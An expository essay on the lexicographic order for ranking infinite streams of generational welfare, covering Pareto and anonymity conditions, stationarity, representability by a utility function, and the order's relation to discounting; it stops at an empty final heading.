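# The lexicographic order on infinite utility sequences and its conflict with equity between generations

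## What does it take to rank endless sequences of welfare?

The lexicographic order on infinite utility sequences is a rule for comparing possible futures by the welfare of the people who live in them. Each future is an endless list of numbers, one per generation. The order ranks higher the list with the larger number at the first place where two lists differ, much as a dictionary sorts words by the first letter that differs. Welfare economists, moral philosophers and set theorists have studied such rankings. The lexicographic order is easy to state and can compare any two futures, but it lets a tiny gain to an early generation outweigh any loss to everyone who comes later. Whether another rule could do as well without that bias is a hard question, and answering it requires some definitions.

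### Why the list has no end

Many public policies reduce present welfare to improve future welfare. Asheim (2016), in *Lecture 1 on distributive intergenerational justice*, lists investment in capital, cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, the protection of biodiversity and the careful use of antibiotics. To compare two such policies, a planner must compare whole histories of welfare and decide how long those histories run.

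Asheim's estimate of the number of future people shows why economists let welfare sequences run forever. About 110 billion people have ever lived, or some 15 for each person alive in 2016. If the Earth stays habitable for another 500 million years, with a steady population of 1.05 billion and an average life of 71 years, about a million people will be born for each person alive today. Khan and Stinchcombe (2023), in *Intergenerational equity and sustainability*, quote his earlier estimate of ten million to one, which is based on a population of ten billion.

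These numbers are huge but finite, so the endless list is a modelling choice, not a forecast. Modellers use it mainly because a finite list needs a last generation, and the answer then depends on where they put it. An early example, *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (Ramsey, 1928), asks how much of its income a nation should save and supposes that the community "goes on for ever". Ramsey also solved the problem for an individual with a fixed lifespan, but had to add an assumption about how much capital the person wants to leave to heirs. When the life is long enough, the best plan is to save at first and spend heavily later. A society with a stipulated final generation would plan in much the same way, around an end date that nobody knows.

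Not everyone accepts this convention. Nakano and Nishimura (2024) argue that an infinite horizon can hide trade-offs between present and future when resources are limited, so they let the planner choose the number of generations. Khan and Stinchcombe keep the infinite horizon but argue that an infinite model should be interpretable as the limit of ever larger finite ones. Most work on ranking futures uses infinite sequences without either change.

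### What one number per generation leaves out

*The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers 2014) sets out the standard model. Time comes in periods 1, 2, 3 and so on, each generation lives for exactly one period, and a single number records its average well-being. The model ignores how welfare is spread within a generation, so a generation in which everybody has 5 gets the same number as one in which half have 10 and half have 0. It also holds population fixed, so it cannot distinguish a policy that leads to a billion people at some level of welfare from one that leads to ten billion at the same level.

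A utility sequence also leaves out who the people are. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020), in *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being*, point out that climate policies affect how many children people have and when, and therefore which people come to exist. The person in the thousandth place in the sequence is usually different under different policies. "Generation 40 is better off under this policy" then means that whoever lives in period 40 under this policy fares better than whoever would have lived then under the alternative, which need not mean that any particular person gains.

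### Streams, orders and functions

A **utility stream** is an infinite sequence x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, ...) in which xₙ is the welfare of generation n. The **utility domain** Y is the set of welfare levels a generation can have. It might contain only 0 ("badly off") and 1 ("well off"), or every number between 0 and 1. The set of all streams over Y is X = Y^N, where N = {1, 2, 3, ...}. With Y = {0, 1}, one member of X is (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), a future in which well-off and badly off generations alternate forever.

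A ranking of X is **complete** if, for any two streams, it ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. Suppose x ranks at least as high as y exactly when every generation has at least as much in x as in y. This ranking is not complete because it doesn't compare (1, 0, 0, ...) with (0, 1, 0, ...), since generation 1 does better in the first stream and generation 2 does better in the second.

A ranking is **transitive** if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, x is also at least as good as z. Majority voting among generations, which prefers whichever stream gives more generations the higher utility, can violate transitivity. Among the streams (3, 2, 1, 0, 0, ...), (2, 1, 3, 0, 0, ...) and (1, 3, 2, 0, 0, ...), the first beats the second by two generations to one, the second beats the third by the same margin, and the third beats the first.

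A **social welfare order** is a complete and transitive ranking. Ranking streams by the welfare of generation 1 alone is a social welfare order, though a callous one. A **social welfare function** gives each stream a real number so that better streams get higher numbers and equally good streams get the same number. In the example, the function is f(x) = x₁. Every such function yields a social welfare order, because the real numbers are completely and transitively ordered, but some social welfare orders have no such function.

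### Three Pareto principles

The least controversial thing to ask of a ranking is that it should count improvements as improvements. Economists name this idea after Vilfredo Pareto, and for infinite streams it comes in three strengths that Lauwers distinguishes. All three agree that if no generation has less in x than in y, then x is at least as good as y. They differ over when x must be strictly better:

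- **Strong Pareto** requires it as soon as one generation has more.
- **Intermediate Pareto** requires it when infinitely many generations have more.
- **Weak Pareto** requires it only when every generation has more.

The table shows the difference by comparing four streams of 0s and 1s with (0, 0, 0, ...), the future in which every generation is badly off.

| Stream | Strong Pareto | Intermediate Pareto | Weak Pareto |
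|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) | strictly better | at least as good | at least as good |
| (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) | strictly better | strictly better | at least as good |
| (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) | strictly better | strictly better | at least as good |
| (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) | strictly better | strictly better | strictly better |

In the third row, weak Pareto permits a tie even though every generation but one has moved from the worst level to the best. Zame's *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (2007) shows that, on this domain, weak Pareto requires a strict preference only for all 1s over all 0s. A ranking can therefore satisfy it by putting (1, 1, 1, ...) on top and treating all other streams as equally good, which would be little help in choosing a climate policy.

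How much a Pareto principle demands depends on Y as well as on its wording, and weak Pareto demands more when Y is richer. If Y contains every number from 0 to 1, then each generation has more in (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ...) than in (0, 0, 0, ...), so weak Pareto requires a strict preference for the first stream. Lauwers notes that a rule ranking streams by their greatest lower bound, the highest level that no generation falls below, violates weak Pareto because it gives both streams the value 0.

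Strong Pareto is the natural starting point. It requires that a sequence rank higher if one generation gains and no other loses, and it is hard to say what could count against such a change. But the condition is demanding here, because a gain to just one generation among infinitely many must make the sequence rank higher.

### Treating generations alike

A **finite permutation** rearranges the entries of a stream while leaving all but finitely many of them in place. The second ethical demand, **finite anonymity**, requires that such a rearrangement leave the stream equally good. For example, swapping the first two entries of (1, 0, 0, ...) gives (0, 1, 0, ...). These streams differ only in when the well-off generation lives, so a finitely anonymous ranking must rank them as equally good. Requiring this for swaps of two generations is enough, because any finite rearrangement is a series of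 swaps, and transitivity then makes the first and last streams in the series equally good.

The condition presupposes that welfare levels are comparable across generations, because otherwise it would make no sense to give generation 2 what generation 1 had. It does not imply that equal outcomes are better or worse than unequal ones. It makes (2, 0, 0, ...) and (0, 2, 0, ...) equally good, but it does not determine whether (1, 1, 0, ...) is better than either.

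Anonymity is limited to finite rearrangements because allowing all rearrangements would conflict with strong Pareto. Asheim and colleagues give the example of (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). Both streams contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so one can match 1s with 1s and 0s with 0s and turn the first into the second by moving infinitely many entries. Under an unrestricted anonymity principle, the two would be equally good. But the second differs from the first only in raising generation 2 from 0 to 1, so it is strictly better under strong Pareto. Finite anonymity avoids this conflict and still rules out a plain preference for earlier dates.

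The classic defence of that verdict is in Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics*. Sidgwick considers conflicts between the interests of posterity and those of people now alive, and holds that the time at which someone lives "cannot affect the value of his happiness from a universal point of view". A utilitarian may still take into account that later people are less certain to exist, and that the effects of our actions on them are less certain. This exception concerns only probability, so two equally certain benefits count the same whatever their dates.

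Ramsey wrote more bluntly that discounting later enjoyments relative to earlier ones is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". He asserts this more than he argues for it, and the same paper then works out the consequences of a constant discount rate. At his illustrative rate, the weight given to welfare halves with each century of delay.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, argues against discounting by asking what principles people would choose in an "original position", an imagined situation in which nobody knows their own place in society or which generation they belong to. Suppose they considered a principle that gives less weight to more distant periods. People in a later period could use the same principle to give less weight to the present. The parties have no more reason to adopt one discount than the other, so they would reject both.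 Rawls concludes that in the usual case, where society discounts the future, the living "take advantage of their position in time to favor their own interests". He too allows for uncertainty.

The main objection to equal treatment is that it seems to require too much of the earliest generations. Under Ramsey's rule, with his illustrative figures, a family with £500 a year should save about £300, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. Lauwers reports a general version of the objection from the economist Kenneth Arrow. If the first generation can make an investment that yields a benefit forever, then without discounting the total gain eventually exceeds any finite loss, so that generation should give up nearly everything. Arrow took this to show that equal treatment, though reasonable in itself, contradicts a strong intuition about how much saving one may demand.

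Rawls accepts that intuition but argues that the demand for heavy sacrifices from poorer generations for the sake of richer ones comes from the utilitarian practice of setting one person's losses against another's gains. He regards discounting the future to soften this demand as an ad hoc repair to a mistaken principle. The formal definitions support his account of where the demand comes from. In moving from (1, 1, 1, ...) to (0, 2, 2, ...), the first generation gives up everything and every later one doubles its welfare. No finite rearrangement of the second stream removes the 0, so finite anonymity and strong Pareto together do not imply that the sacrifice is an improvement. That conclusion requires a further principle about trading losses against gains.

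### Why adding up fails

For a finite list of generations, the utilitarian total would meet every demand so far. It ranks every pair of lists, rises whenever any generation gains, ignores the order of the entries, and can be stated in one line. It no longer meets all of these demands when the list is endless.

The welfare streams (1, 1, 1, ...) and (2, 2, 2, ...) both sum to infinity, so ranking streams by their totals makes them equally good. But every generation has twice as much welfare in the second stream, so this ranking violates even weak Pareto. If welfare can be negative, some streams have no total at all. The running total of (1, −1, 1, −1, ...), for example, alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

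Ramsey got round the problem by assuming a highest obtainable rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and summing the amounts by which each moment falls short of it. If Bliss is 2 and we count by generations, (1, 2, 2, ...) falls short by 1 in total and (0, 2, 2, ...) by 2, so the first is better. The stream (1, 1.5, 1.75, ...), which halves its distance from Bliss each time, falls short by 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2. The method works for streams that reach Bliss or approach it fast enough, but it cannot rank (1, 1, 1, ...) against (0, 0, 0, ...), since both shortfalls are infinite. This did not matter for Ramsey's purpose, because he argued that a community can always move towards Bliss by saving, and that doing so is infinitely better than anything else. A ranking of all streams, however, must also compare those with infinite shortfalls.

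Discounting is another way to get finite totals. For example, we can multiply the welfare of generation 1 by 1/2, that of generation 2 by 1/4, that of generation 3 by 1/8 and so on, then add the results. The total is 1 for (1, 1, 1, ...) and 2 for (2, 2, 2, ...). If welfare levels are bounded, this sum is a social welfare function that satisfies strong Pareto. But it violates finite anonymity, because the total is 1/2 for (1, 0, 0, ...) and 1/4 for (0, 1, 0, ...).

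### Four demands at once

Besides transitivity, which we take for granted, four requirements matter from here on: completeness, Pareto, anonymity and explicitness. A ranking is explicit if someone can state its rule without using the Axiom of Choice, a principle of set theory under which certain objects exist even though nobody can specify them.

A ranking can meet any three of four demands: that it be complete, Paretian, anonymous and explicitly defined. Ranking all streams as equally good violates only Pareto. Another rule prefers x to y exactly when some finite rearrangement of x gives every generation at least as much as y does and at least one generation more. This rule is explicit, Paretian and anonymous, but it cannot compare (3, 0, 0, ...) with (1, 1, 0, ...). Zame recounts a proof by Lars-Gunnar Svensson that complete, Paretian and anonymous rankings exist, but the proof uses the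 Axiom of Choice and does not produce a usable one. Asheim (2010) states in *Intergenerational Equity* that no explicitly defined ranking of all pairs can both treat generations equally and be sensitive to each generation's interests. The lexicographic order is complete, strongly Paretian and explicit, but it is not anonymous, since it puts (1, 0, 0, ...) above (0, 1, 0, ...).

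## How does the lexicographic order rank any two streams?

The lexicographic order compares two streams x and y at the first generation where they differ. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020), in *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto*, define x as strictly better than y if and only if there is a generation n such that xₙ > yₙ and xₖ = yₖ for every k < n. Streams that never differ are identical, so they tie.

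Dictionaries put "carbon" before "carpet" by the same rule, which mathematicians also call "the principle of first difference", according to the entry *Lexicographic order* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. Unlike infinite streams, words end, so a dictionary also needs a convention for ordering "car" and "carbon". The usual one, as nLab's *lexicographic order* explains, treats the missing letter as an extra symbol that comes before all the others.

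| Stream A | Stream B | First difference | Better stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) | (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) | generation 1 | A |
| (3, 0, 0, 0, ...) | (1, 1, 0, 0, ...) | generation 1 | A |
| (5, 5, 2, 9, 9, 9, ...) | (5, 5, 3, 0, 0, 0, ...) | generation 3 | B |
| 1 for every generation | 1 for every generation except the 1,000th, which gets 0 | generation 1,000 | A |

The rearrangement rule at the end of the previous section cannot compare the streams in the second row or, as Dubey and colleagues point out, the alternating streams in the top row. The lexicographic order ranks both pairs. In the third row, it ranks stream B higher because generation 3 has one unit more in B, even though every later generation has nine units less. B would still rank higher if generation 3's advantage were a thousandth of a unit.

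The lexicographic order is easily confused with leximin because their names are similar. Leximin, as Asheim and Zuber describe it, gives extreme priority to the generation with the lowest consumption, whichever one that is. It ranks (2, 3, 9, 9, ...) above (5, 1, 9, 9, ...) because the worst-off generation has 2 instead of 1. The lexicographic order gives the reverse ranking because generation 1 has 5 instead of 2.

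### Why it ranks every pair consistently

The lexicographic order is complete because every non-empty set of positive integers has a smallest member. If two streams x and y are different, the set of generations at which they differ is not empty, so it has a first member, n. The welfare levels xₙ and yₙ are different real numbers, so one is larger, and the stream with the larger level at n is better. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders*, use the same step to prove completeness for a fairer rule, which applies lexicographic comparison to coded versions of the streams.

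This argument does not require adding up welfare, so it also applies to streams without a finite total. For example, the stream (1, −1, 1, −1, ...) has no total, but it ranks above (0, 0, 0, ...) because generation 1 does better in it. The argument holds for any welfare domain Y, whether Y contains two levels or every real number.

The argument also shows that two different streams never tie, because there is always a first difference and it favours one of them. Few rankings rule out ties in this way. Ranking streams by their lowest welfare level, for example, produces many ties. Finite anonymity requires some different streams to tie, so the lexicographic order violates it.

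For transitivity, suppose x is better than y, with their first difference at generation m, and y is better than z, with their first difference at generation n. Let k be the earlier of m and n. Before generation k all three streams agree. At generation k there are three possibilities:

- If m comes before n, then xₖ > yₖ = zₖ.
- If n comes before m, then xₖ = yₖ > zₖ.
- If m and n are the same, then xₖ > yₖ > zₖ.

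The lexicographic order is transitive. Suppose x is better than y and y is better than z, and let k be the earlier of the two generations at which these pairs first differ. Then x and z first differ at k, and x has more there, so x is better than z. For example, (4, 2, 7, 0, ...) beats (4, 2, 5, 0, ...) at generation 3, and (4, 2, 5, 0, ...) beats (4, 1, 9, 0, ...) at generation 2. So (4, 2, 7, 0, ...) beats (4, 1, 9, 0, ...) at generation 2, where it has 2 rather than 1. Transitivity also holds when streams tie, since only identical streams tie.

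Strong Pareto is the easiest property to prove. If no generation has less in x than in y and at least one has more, then x has more at every place where the streams differ, including the first, so x is better. The weaker Pareto principles follow.

The lexicographic order is therefore a social welfare order, as defined earlier, and is strongly Paretian. It also requires unusually little of a welfare measure, because it only compares a generation's welfare in one stream with the same generation's welfare in the other. If we multiplied generation 2's welfare by 100 in every stream, or put generation 3's on a different scale, no ranking would change as long as more welfare still got a higher number.

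### What happens to the parts two streams share

If two policies lead to the same welfare for generation 1, it seems reasonable to delete that generation from both streams and compare the rest. Tjalling Koopmans introduced a condition of this kind, which economists call **stationarity**, in 1960. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) states it as follows: for any common first term z, the stream (z, x₁, x₂, ...) is at least as good as (z, y₁, y₂, ...) exactly when (x₁, x₂, ...) is at least as good as (y₁, y₂, ...).

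The lexicographic order satisfies stationarity because putting the same term at the start of both streams only moves their first difference from generation n to generation n + 1, where the same stream still has more. An equivalent definition on nLab makes this obvious, since it compares the first terms and, if they are equal, compares the remaining streams by the same rule.

Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) note in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* that applying stationarity repeatedly allows one to delete any number of initial generations that two streams share. Lauwers explains that if two policies have the same effects on the first t generations, a planner ranks them as though generation t + 1 were the first. So distant people still count in some comparisons. If two policies differ only from generation 40 onwards, generation 40 has the same priority over generation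 41 that generation 1 normally has over generation 2.

**Independence**, also called separability, extends the idea to shared parts anywhere in the stream. In *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products*, Pivato (2011) defines it to mean that if two streams agree on any group of generations, replacing the shared welfare levels there with any other shared levels leaves the ranking unchanged. For example, (1, 5, 0, 5, 5, ...) and (0, 5, 2, 5, 5, ...) agree except at generations 1 and 3. Replacing each shared 5 with 0 gives (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, ...) and (0, 0, 2, 0, 0, ...). The streams still differ at the same generations, with the same welfare levels there, so the lexicographic order ranks the stream that starts with 1 higher in both cases.

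Independence is easier to dispute than stationarity, because it implies that the right trade-off between generations 1 and 3 cannot depend on whether everyone else is rich or destitute, or on what generation 2 got used to. Lauwers reports that Koopmans did not consider his own version realistic and adopted it to make the analysis easier.

Adding up discounted welfare also satisfies stationarity and independence, so these conditions do not single out the lexicographic order. They come much closer to doing so if welfare levels are not comparable across generations. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice*, study rules that start from each generation's preferences over its own outcomes and produce a complete and transitive ranking of streams. They impose four conditions:

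- If every generation prefers x to y, society does too.
- If every generation is indifferent between x and y, so is society.
- Society's ranking of x and y depends only on how the generations rank x and y.
- If x and y agree at generation 1, deleting that generation's outcome together with its preferences does not change the ranking.

Only one rule satisfies all four conditions. It ranks two streams by generation 1's preference, or by generation 2's if generation 1 is indifferent, and so on. Bossert and Suzumura call this rule the "chronological dictatorship". It is the lexicographic order when every generation simply wants more welfare.

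The core of their proof needs only four streams. Call a group of generations decisive if society prefers one stream to another whenever everybody in the group does. Under the first and third conditions, a theorem of Hansson's, which Bossert and Suzumura adapt to their setting, implies that for any group either the group or everyone outside it is decisive, and that the overlap of two decisive groups is decisive. Now let

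- a = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...)
- b = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...)
- c = (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), which is a 1 followed by a
- d = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which is a 0 followed by b.

The stream a is a 1 followed by b, and b is a 0 followed by a. Suppose the even-numbered generations are decisive. Then society prefers b to a, and stationarity implies that it prefers a to c and d to b. By transitivity it prefers d to c. But every even-numbered generation does better in c than in d, so society must prefer c to d, which is a contradiction. So the odd-numbered generations are decisive, and society prefers a to b. The same steps now show that it prefers c to d. Generations 3, 5, 7, ... do better in d, so they cannot be decisive, and therefore generations 1, 2, 4, 6, ... are. This group and the odd-numbered generations have only generation 1 in common, so generation 1 is decisive on its own.

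The result depends heavily on the third condition. Under that condition, society cannot consider that generation 1 would lose a little and generation 2 would gain a lot, because preferences alone do not reveal the sizes of gains and losses. Anyone who thinks these sizes can be compared can accept stationarity without accepting a dictatorship.

### How much of each stream the ranking uses

Two streams contain an infinite amount of information, and the order usually ignores nearly all of it. To see how much, we can compare streams drawn at random. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, use two probability distributions. In the first, a fair coin toss sets each generation's welfare to 0 or 1. In the second, each generation's welfare is drawn uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1. All draws are independent.

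If separate fair coin tosses set each generation's utility in two streams, the streams agree at any given generation with probability 1/2. They first differ at generation n if they agree n − 1 times and then differ, which has probability (1/2)ⁿ. Half of all comparisons are therefore decided at generation 1, three quarters by generation 2, and more than 99% by generation 7. The probability that the streams never differ is zero.

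The average number of generations one has to read is 1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + ... = 2. Stationarity gives the same result more quickly. One always reads generation 1, and with probability 1/2 the streams agree there and the comparison starts again from generation 2. So the average E satisfies E = 1 + E/2, which gives E = 2.

Finer welfare scales shorten the comparison further. With ten equally likely levels, generation 1 settles 90% of comparisons, and the average number of generations read is 10/9, or about 1.1. With uniform draws from the interval between 0 and 1, the probability that generation 1 has exactly the same welfare in x and y is zero, so with probability 1 the ranking depends only on generation 1.

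I would not read these figures as estimates of how often later generations would matter in practice, because real policies are not random draws. Two policies for storing nuclear waste, for example, might have identical effects for centuries before they first differ. But the uniform case is still informative about policies that burden the present generation for the sake of later ones. If welfare is a continuous quantity, almost any such policy changes generation 1's welfare at least slightly, and the order rejects it if the change is a loss. Rounding welfare to a coarser scale would give later generations more influence, but the ranking would then depend on where the rounding thresholds lie.

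Someone who reads two different streams from the beginning can rank them after finitely many steps. If the streams are identical, the reader can never rule out a later difference this way. Confirming a tie therefore requires other knowledge about the streams, such as a formula for each.

### Why there must be a first generation

The completeness proof used the fact that the generations are **well-ordered**, meaning that every non-empty set of them has a first member. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry includes this condition in its definition of the lexicographic order and notes that without it the resulting relation may not be an order in the usual sense.

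Suppose time had no beginning, so that generations ran ..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, .... Compare a stream in which every generation has 1 with one in which every generation has 0. Every generation is better off in the stream of 1s, but there is no first generation at which the streams differ, because every generation has an earlier one. The rule therefore does not rank the two streams, so it is incomplete and violates even weak Pareto.

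Calling such pairs tied would make the order complete but break transitivity. Suppose x has 1 at every generation, y has 0 at every generation, and z is the same as x except that generation 5 has 0. Neither x nor z has a first difference from y, so both would tie with y, and transitivity would require them to tie with each other. But x and z first differ at generation 5, where x is better, so x ranks above z.

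Pairs of streams with no first difference are common when generations stretch back forever. If coin tosses determine each generation's welfare in both streams, the streams can first differ at a given generation only if they agree at all the infinitely many generations before it. That has probability zero. Since there are only countably many generations, the probability that there is any first difference is also zero. The order therefore ranks almost no pairs, whereas if there were a first generation it would rank almost every pair, usually within a few generations.

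The lexicographic rule can fail to rank two histories even when time has a first moment. Pivato also considers histories in continuous time, with a moment for every real number from 0 upwards. Suppose two histories are equal at time 0 and one is better at every later moment. The rule still cannot rank them, because between 0 and any later moment there is always another, so there is no first moment at which they differ.

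I don't think this limitation matters much for practical decisions. Policies cannot change the past, so the streams we choose between agree on every past generation, however many there were, and only finitely many generations are affected before any given date. The limitation matters more for someone who uses the order to judge whole histories of the universe.

### Numbering people who have no natural order

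Generations come in a sequence, but other infinite populations may not. For example, infinitely many people might live at the same time on different planets. To apply the lexicographic order, we would first have to number them, and the ranking can depend on the numbering. Suppose Ann has welfare 1 and Bob has welfare 0 in world A, the reverse is true in world B, and everyone else has the same welfare in both. The order ranks A above B if Ann's number is lower than Bob's, and B above A otherwise.

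Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, study rankings that avoid this dependence. Permutation Invariance requires that the ranking of two worlds stay the same when we rearrange the welfare levels in both worlds in the same way. Swapping Ann and Bob turns A into B and B into A, so a complete ranking that satisfies this condition must rank the two worlds as equally good. The lexicographic order has no ties between different worlds, so it violates Permutation Invariance under every numbering.

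The rankings that hold under every numbering are exactly those that strong Pareto already gives. If somebody is better off in B than in A, we can give that person the number 1, and B ranks higher. So A ranks above B under every numbering only if nobody is better off in B and somebody is better off in A. For a population with no natural order, everything the lexicographic order adds to Pareto comes from the choice of numbering. Some populations cannot be numbered 1, 2, 3, .... If there is a person for every real number, we would need some other well-ordering, and only the Axiom of Choice guarantees that one exists.

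The lexicographic order usually ranks generations by date, but other orderings are possible. If we gave priority to generation 2, then generation 1, then generation 3 and so on, the proofs of completeness, transitivity, strong Pareto and independence would still work, but stationarity would fail. Under stationarity, putting a common term in front of every stream leaves their ranking unchanged. So if generation 2 has priority over generation 1, generation 3 must have priority over generation 2, generation 4 over generation 3, and so on, and no generation can be first. Stationarity therefore requires priority to follow chronological order.

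## Can the ranking be expressed as a number, and how is it related to discounting?

A social welfare order is enough to choose between two policies. A planner with many policies to compare would rather have a social welfare function, because the best policy is then the one with the largest number. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020) point out in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* that economists cannot use their usual maximisation techniques without such a function.

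The lexicographic order has such a function exactly when the utility domain Y, the set of welfare levels a generation can have, is **countable**. This means that all the members of Y can be put in a list with a first entry, a second entry and so on. Every finite set is countable, and so is the set of all fractions, but the set of all real numbers between 0 and 1 is not.

### Too many intervals for the number line

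Gérard Debreu gave the argument for the uncountable case in 1954. Banerjee (2018) writes it out for two dimensions in *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*, and it carries over directly to streams. Suppose Y is uncountable and some social welfare function W represents the order. Pick two levels a < b in Y. For each level y in Y, let low(y) be the stream (y, a, a, a, ...) and high(y) the stream (y, b, b, b, ...).

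1. The streams low(y) and high(y) agree at generation 1, and high(y) has more at generation 2. So W(high(y)) is larger than W(low(y)), and the numbers between them form an interval of positive length.
2. If y < z, every stream that starts with z beats every stream that starts with y. In particular low(z) beats high(y), so the interval for y lies entirely below the interval for z.
3. Every interval of positive length contains a fraction. The intervals do not overlap, so each level in Y gets a fraction that no other level has.
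4. There are only countably many fractions, so Y must be countable, which contradicts the assumption.

The lexicographic order can lack a utility function even with two coordinates instead of infinitely many. Knoblauch (2003), in *Continuous Lexicographic Preferences*, gives an example in which the first coordinate can be any number above 0 and up to 1, and the second is either 0 or 1. No utility function represents the lexicographic order on these pairs, because each of the uncountably many values of the first coordinate would need its own interval of utility values, and the real line has room for only countably many non-overlapping intervals.

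A ranking can lack a social welfare function even if it doesn't favour early generations. Banerjee extends the argument to rules that compare one feature first and use a second only to break ties. One example compares two people's total welfare, x₁ + x₂, and breaks ties by x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂), which for a fixed total is larger when the split is more equal. Both (5, 5) and (4, 6) add up to 10, but the tie-breaker is 2.5 for the first and 2.4 for the second, so the rule ranks (5, 5) higher. This rule treats the two people alike, but no social welfare function represents it, because there are uncountably many possible totals and each needs its own interval of real numbers.

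Debreu also found a general test. According to *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024), a complete and transitive ranking has a utility function if and only if it is "Debreu separable", meaning that there is a countable set of benchmarks such that, whenever one option is better than another, some benchmark lies between them or ties with one of them. Any benchmark between low(y) and high(y) must start with y, so an uncountable Y needs uncountably many benchmarks.

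If Y is countable, the streams that stay constant from some generation onwards can serve as benchmarks. Suppose y beats x and they first differ at generation n. If every later entry of y is the lowest level in Y, then y is itself a benchmark. Otherwise some later entry yₘ is higher than some level c in Y, and (y₁, ..., yₘ₋₁, c, c, ...) is worse than y but better than x. There are only countably many benchmarks, because each consists of finitely many entries followed by one repeated level.

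The lack of a utility function does not clearly count against the order. Knoblauch mentions the view that a reasonable person's preferences cannot be lexicographic, because reasonable preferences should have a utility function, and replies that this argument does not apply to groups. For example, each executive in a team might have a utility function. The top executive chooses between two options unless she is indifferent, in which case her deputy chooses, and so on down the line. This procedure is coherent, but the team may have no utility function. With generations in place of executives, this procedure is the chronological dictatorship of Bossert and Suzumura.

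Lacking a single quantity to maximise also matters little in practice when the planner chooses from a finite set of streams. The planner can keep the streams that are best for generation 1, then those among them that are best for generation 2, and so on until only one is left.

### Building the number when levels can be listed

The test shows that a social welfare function exists when Y is countable, but constructing one directly makes it clearer what the number is. List the members of Y in any order as c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, and give them slots of length 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Arrange the slots between 0 and 1 so that higher welfare levels are further to the right. The slot of a level c then starts at s(c), the combined length of the slots of all lower levels. Use only the left half of each slot, which leaves a gap before the next slot, and let w(c) be the length of that half.

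Generation 1's welfare level corresponds to one of these half-slots. That half-slot contains a smaller copy of the whole arrangement, in which generation 2's level corresponds to a half-slot, and so on for each later generation. Each half-slot chosen this way is at most a quarter as long as the one before, so the half-slots shrink to a single point, which is the stream's number W(x).

With levels 0, 1 and 2, listed in that order, the half-slots are:

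| Level | Slot starts at | Part of the slot in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.8125 |

Any stream that starts (1, 0, ...) gets a number between 0.5 and about 0.531, and any stream that starts (1, 2, ...) gets one between about 0.594 and 0.602. In general, two streams that first differ at generation n share an interval up to generation n − 1 and then fall into separate parts of it. The better stream falls into the higher part, so it always gets the higher number.

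For Y = {0, 1} there is a neater formula:

W(x) = x₁/3 + x₂/9 + x₃/27 + ... = Σ xₙ/3ⁿ

A stream that starts with 0 has a sum of at most 1/9 + 1/27 + ... = 1/6, while a stream that starts with 1 has a sum of at least 1/3. If the first difference comes later, both streams have the same sum up to that point, and the same comparison applies to the remaining terms on a smaller scale.

### Discounting with a very small factor

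The formula with powers of 3 is a discounted sum. **Discounted utility** ranks streams by

D(x) = x₁ + δx₂ + δ²x₃ + δ³x₄ + ...

where δ, the **discount factor**, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight each generation gets relative to the one before. If δ = 1/3, D(x) is three times the sum above and ranks streams in the same way. Discounted utility with a small enough δ therefore reproduces the lexicographic order on streams of 0s and 1s.

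To see how small δ must be in general, suppose x and y first differ at generation n. Let d be the size of that difference, with x having more, and suppose that no later difference is larger than M. Then

D(x) − D(y) = δⁿ⁻¹ (d + δe₁ + δ²e₂ + ...)

where e₁, e₂, ... are the later differences. In the worst case for x, every one of them is −M, and the bracket equals d − Mδ/(1 − δ). This is positive exactly when

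δ < d/(d + M).

Any factor below this threshold therefore ranks x above y, as the lexicographic order does. In the earlier example of (5, 5, 3, 0, 0, ...) against (5, 5, 2, 9, 9, ...), d is 1 and M is 9, so the threshold is 1/10. This threshold is exact because every later generation gets the full 9 units less in the first stream than in the second. The two streams tie at δ = 1/10, and the second ranks higher when δ is larger.

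When the later differences are smaller or have mixed signs, the two rules can agree well above the threshold. Lauwers describes a forest that generations can either preserve, which gives everyone 0.25 forever, or exhaust after a period of restraint. The second plan gives 0.1 to the first n generations, 1 to the next n, and 0 to everyone after that. The lexicographic order chooses preservation because generation 1 gets 0.25 instead of 0.1. Here d is 0.15 and M is 0.75, so the rules must agree for every discount factor below 1/6. They actually agree up to about 0.22, above which discounted utility favours exhausting the forest for some choice of n. Lauwers uses the example to show that discounting is short-sighted, but extreme impatience preserves the forest here because preservation is also better for the first generation.

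For any two bounded streams, then, discounted utility agrees with the lexicographic order once δ is close enough to 0. In this sense, the lexicographic order is the limit of the discounted rankings as δ shrinks toward 0. It differs from the ranking at δ = 0, where D(x) is just x₁ and any two streams with the same first term tie.

Leximin is similarly related to rank-discounted utilitarianism, a kind of discounting in which a generation's weight depends on how well off it is rather than when it lives, with the most weight on the worst-off. Asheim and Zuber (2013) show in *A complete and strongly anonymous leximin relation on infinite streams* that their version of leximin is the limit of this rule as the discount factor approaches zero, whichever utility function the rule uses.

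### How impatient is a factor of one half?

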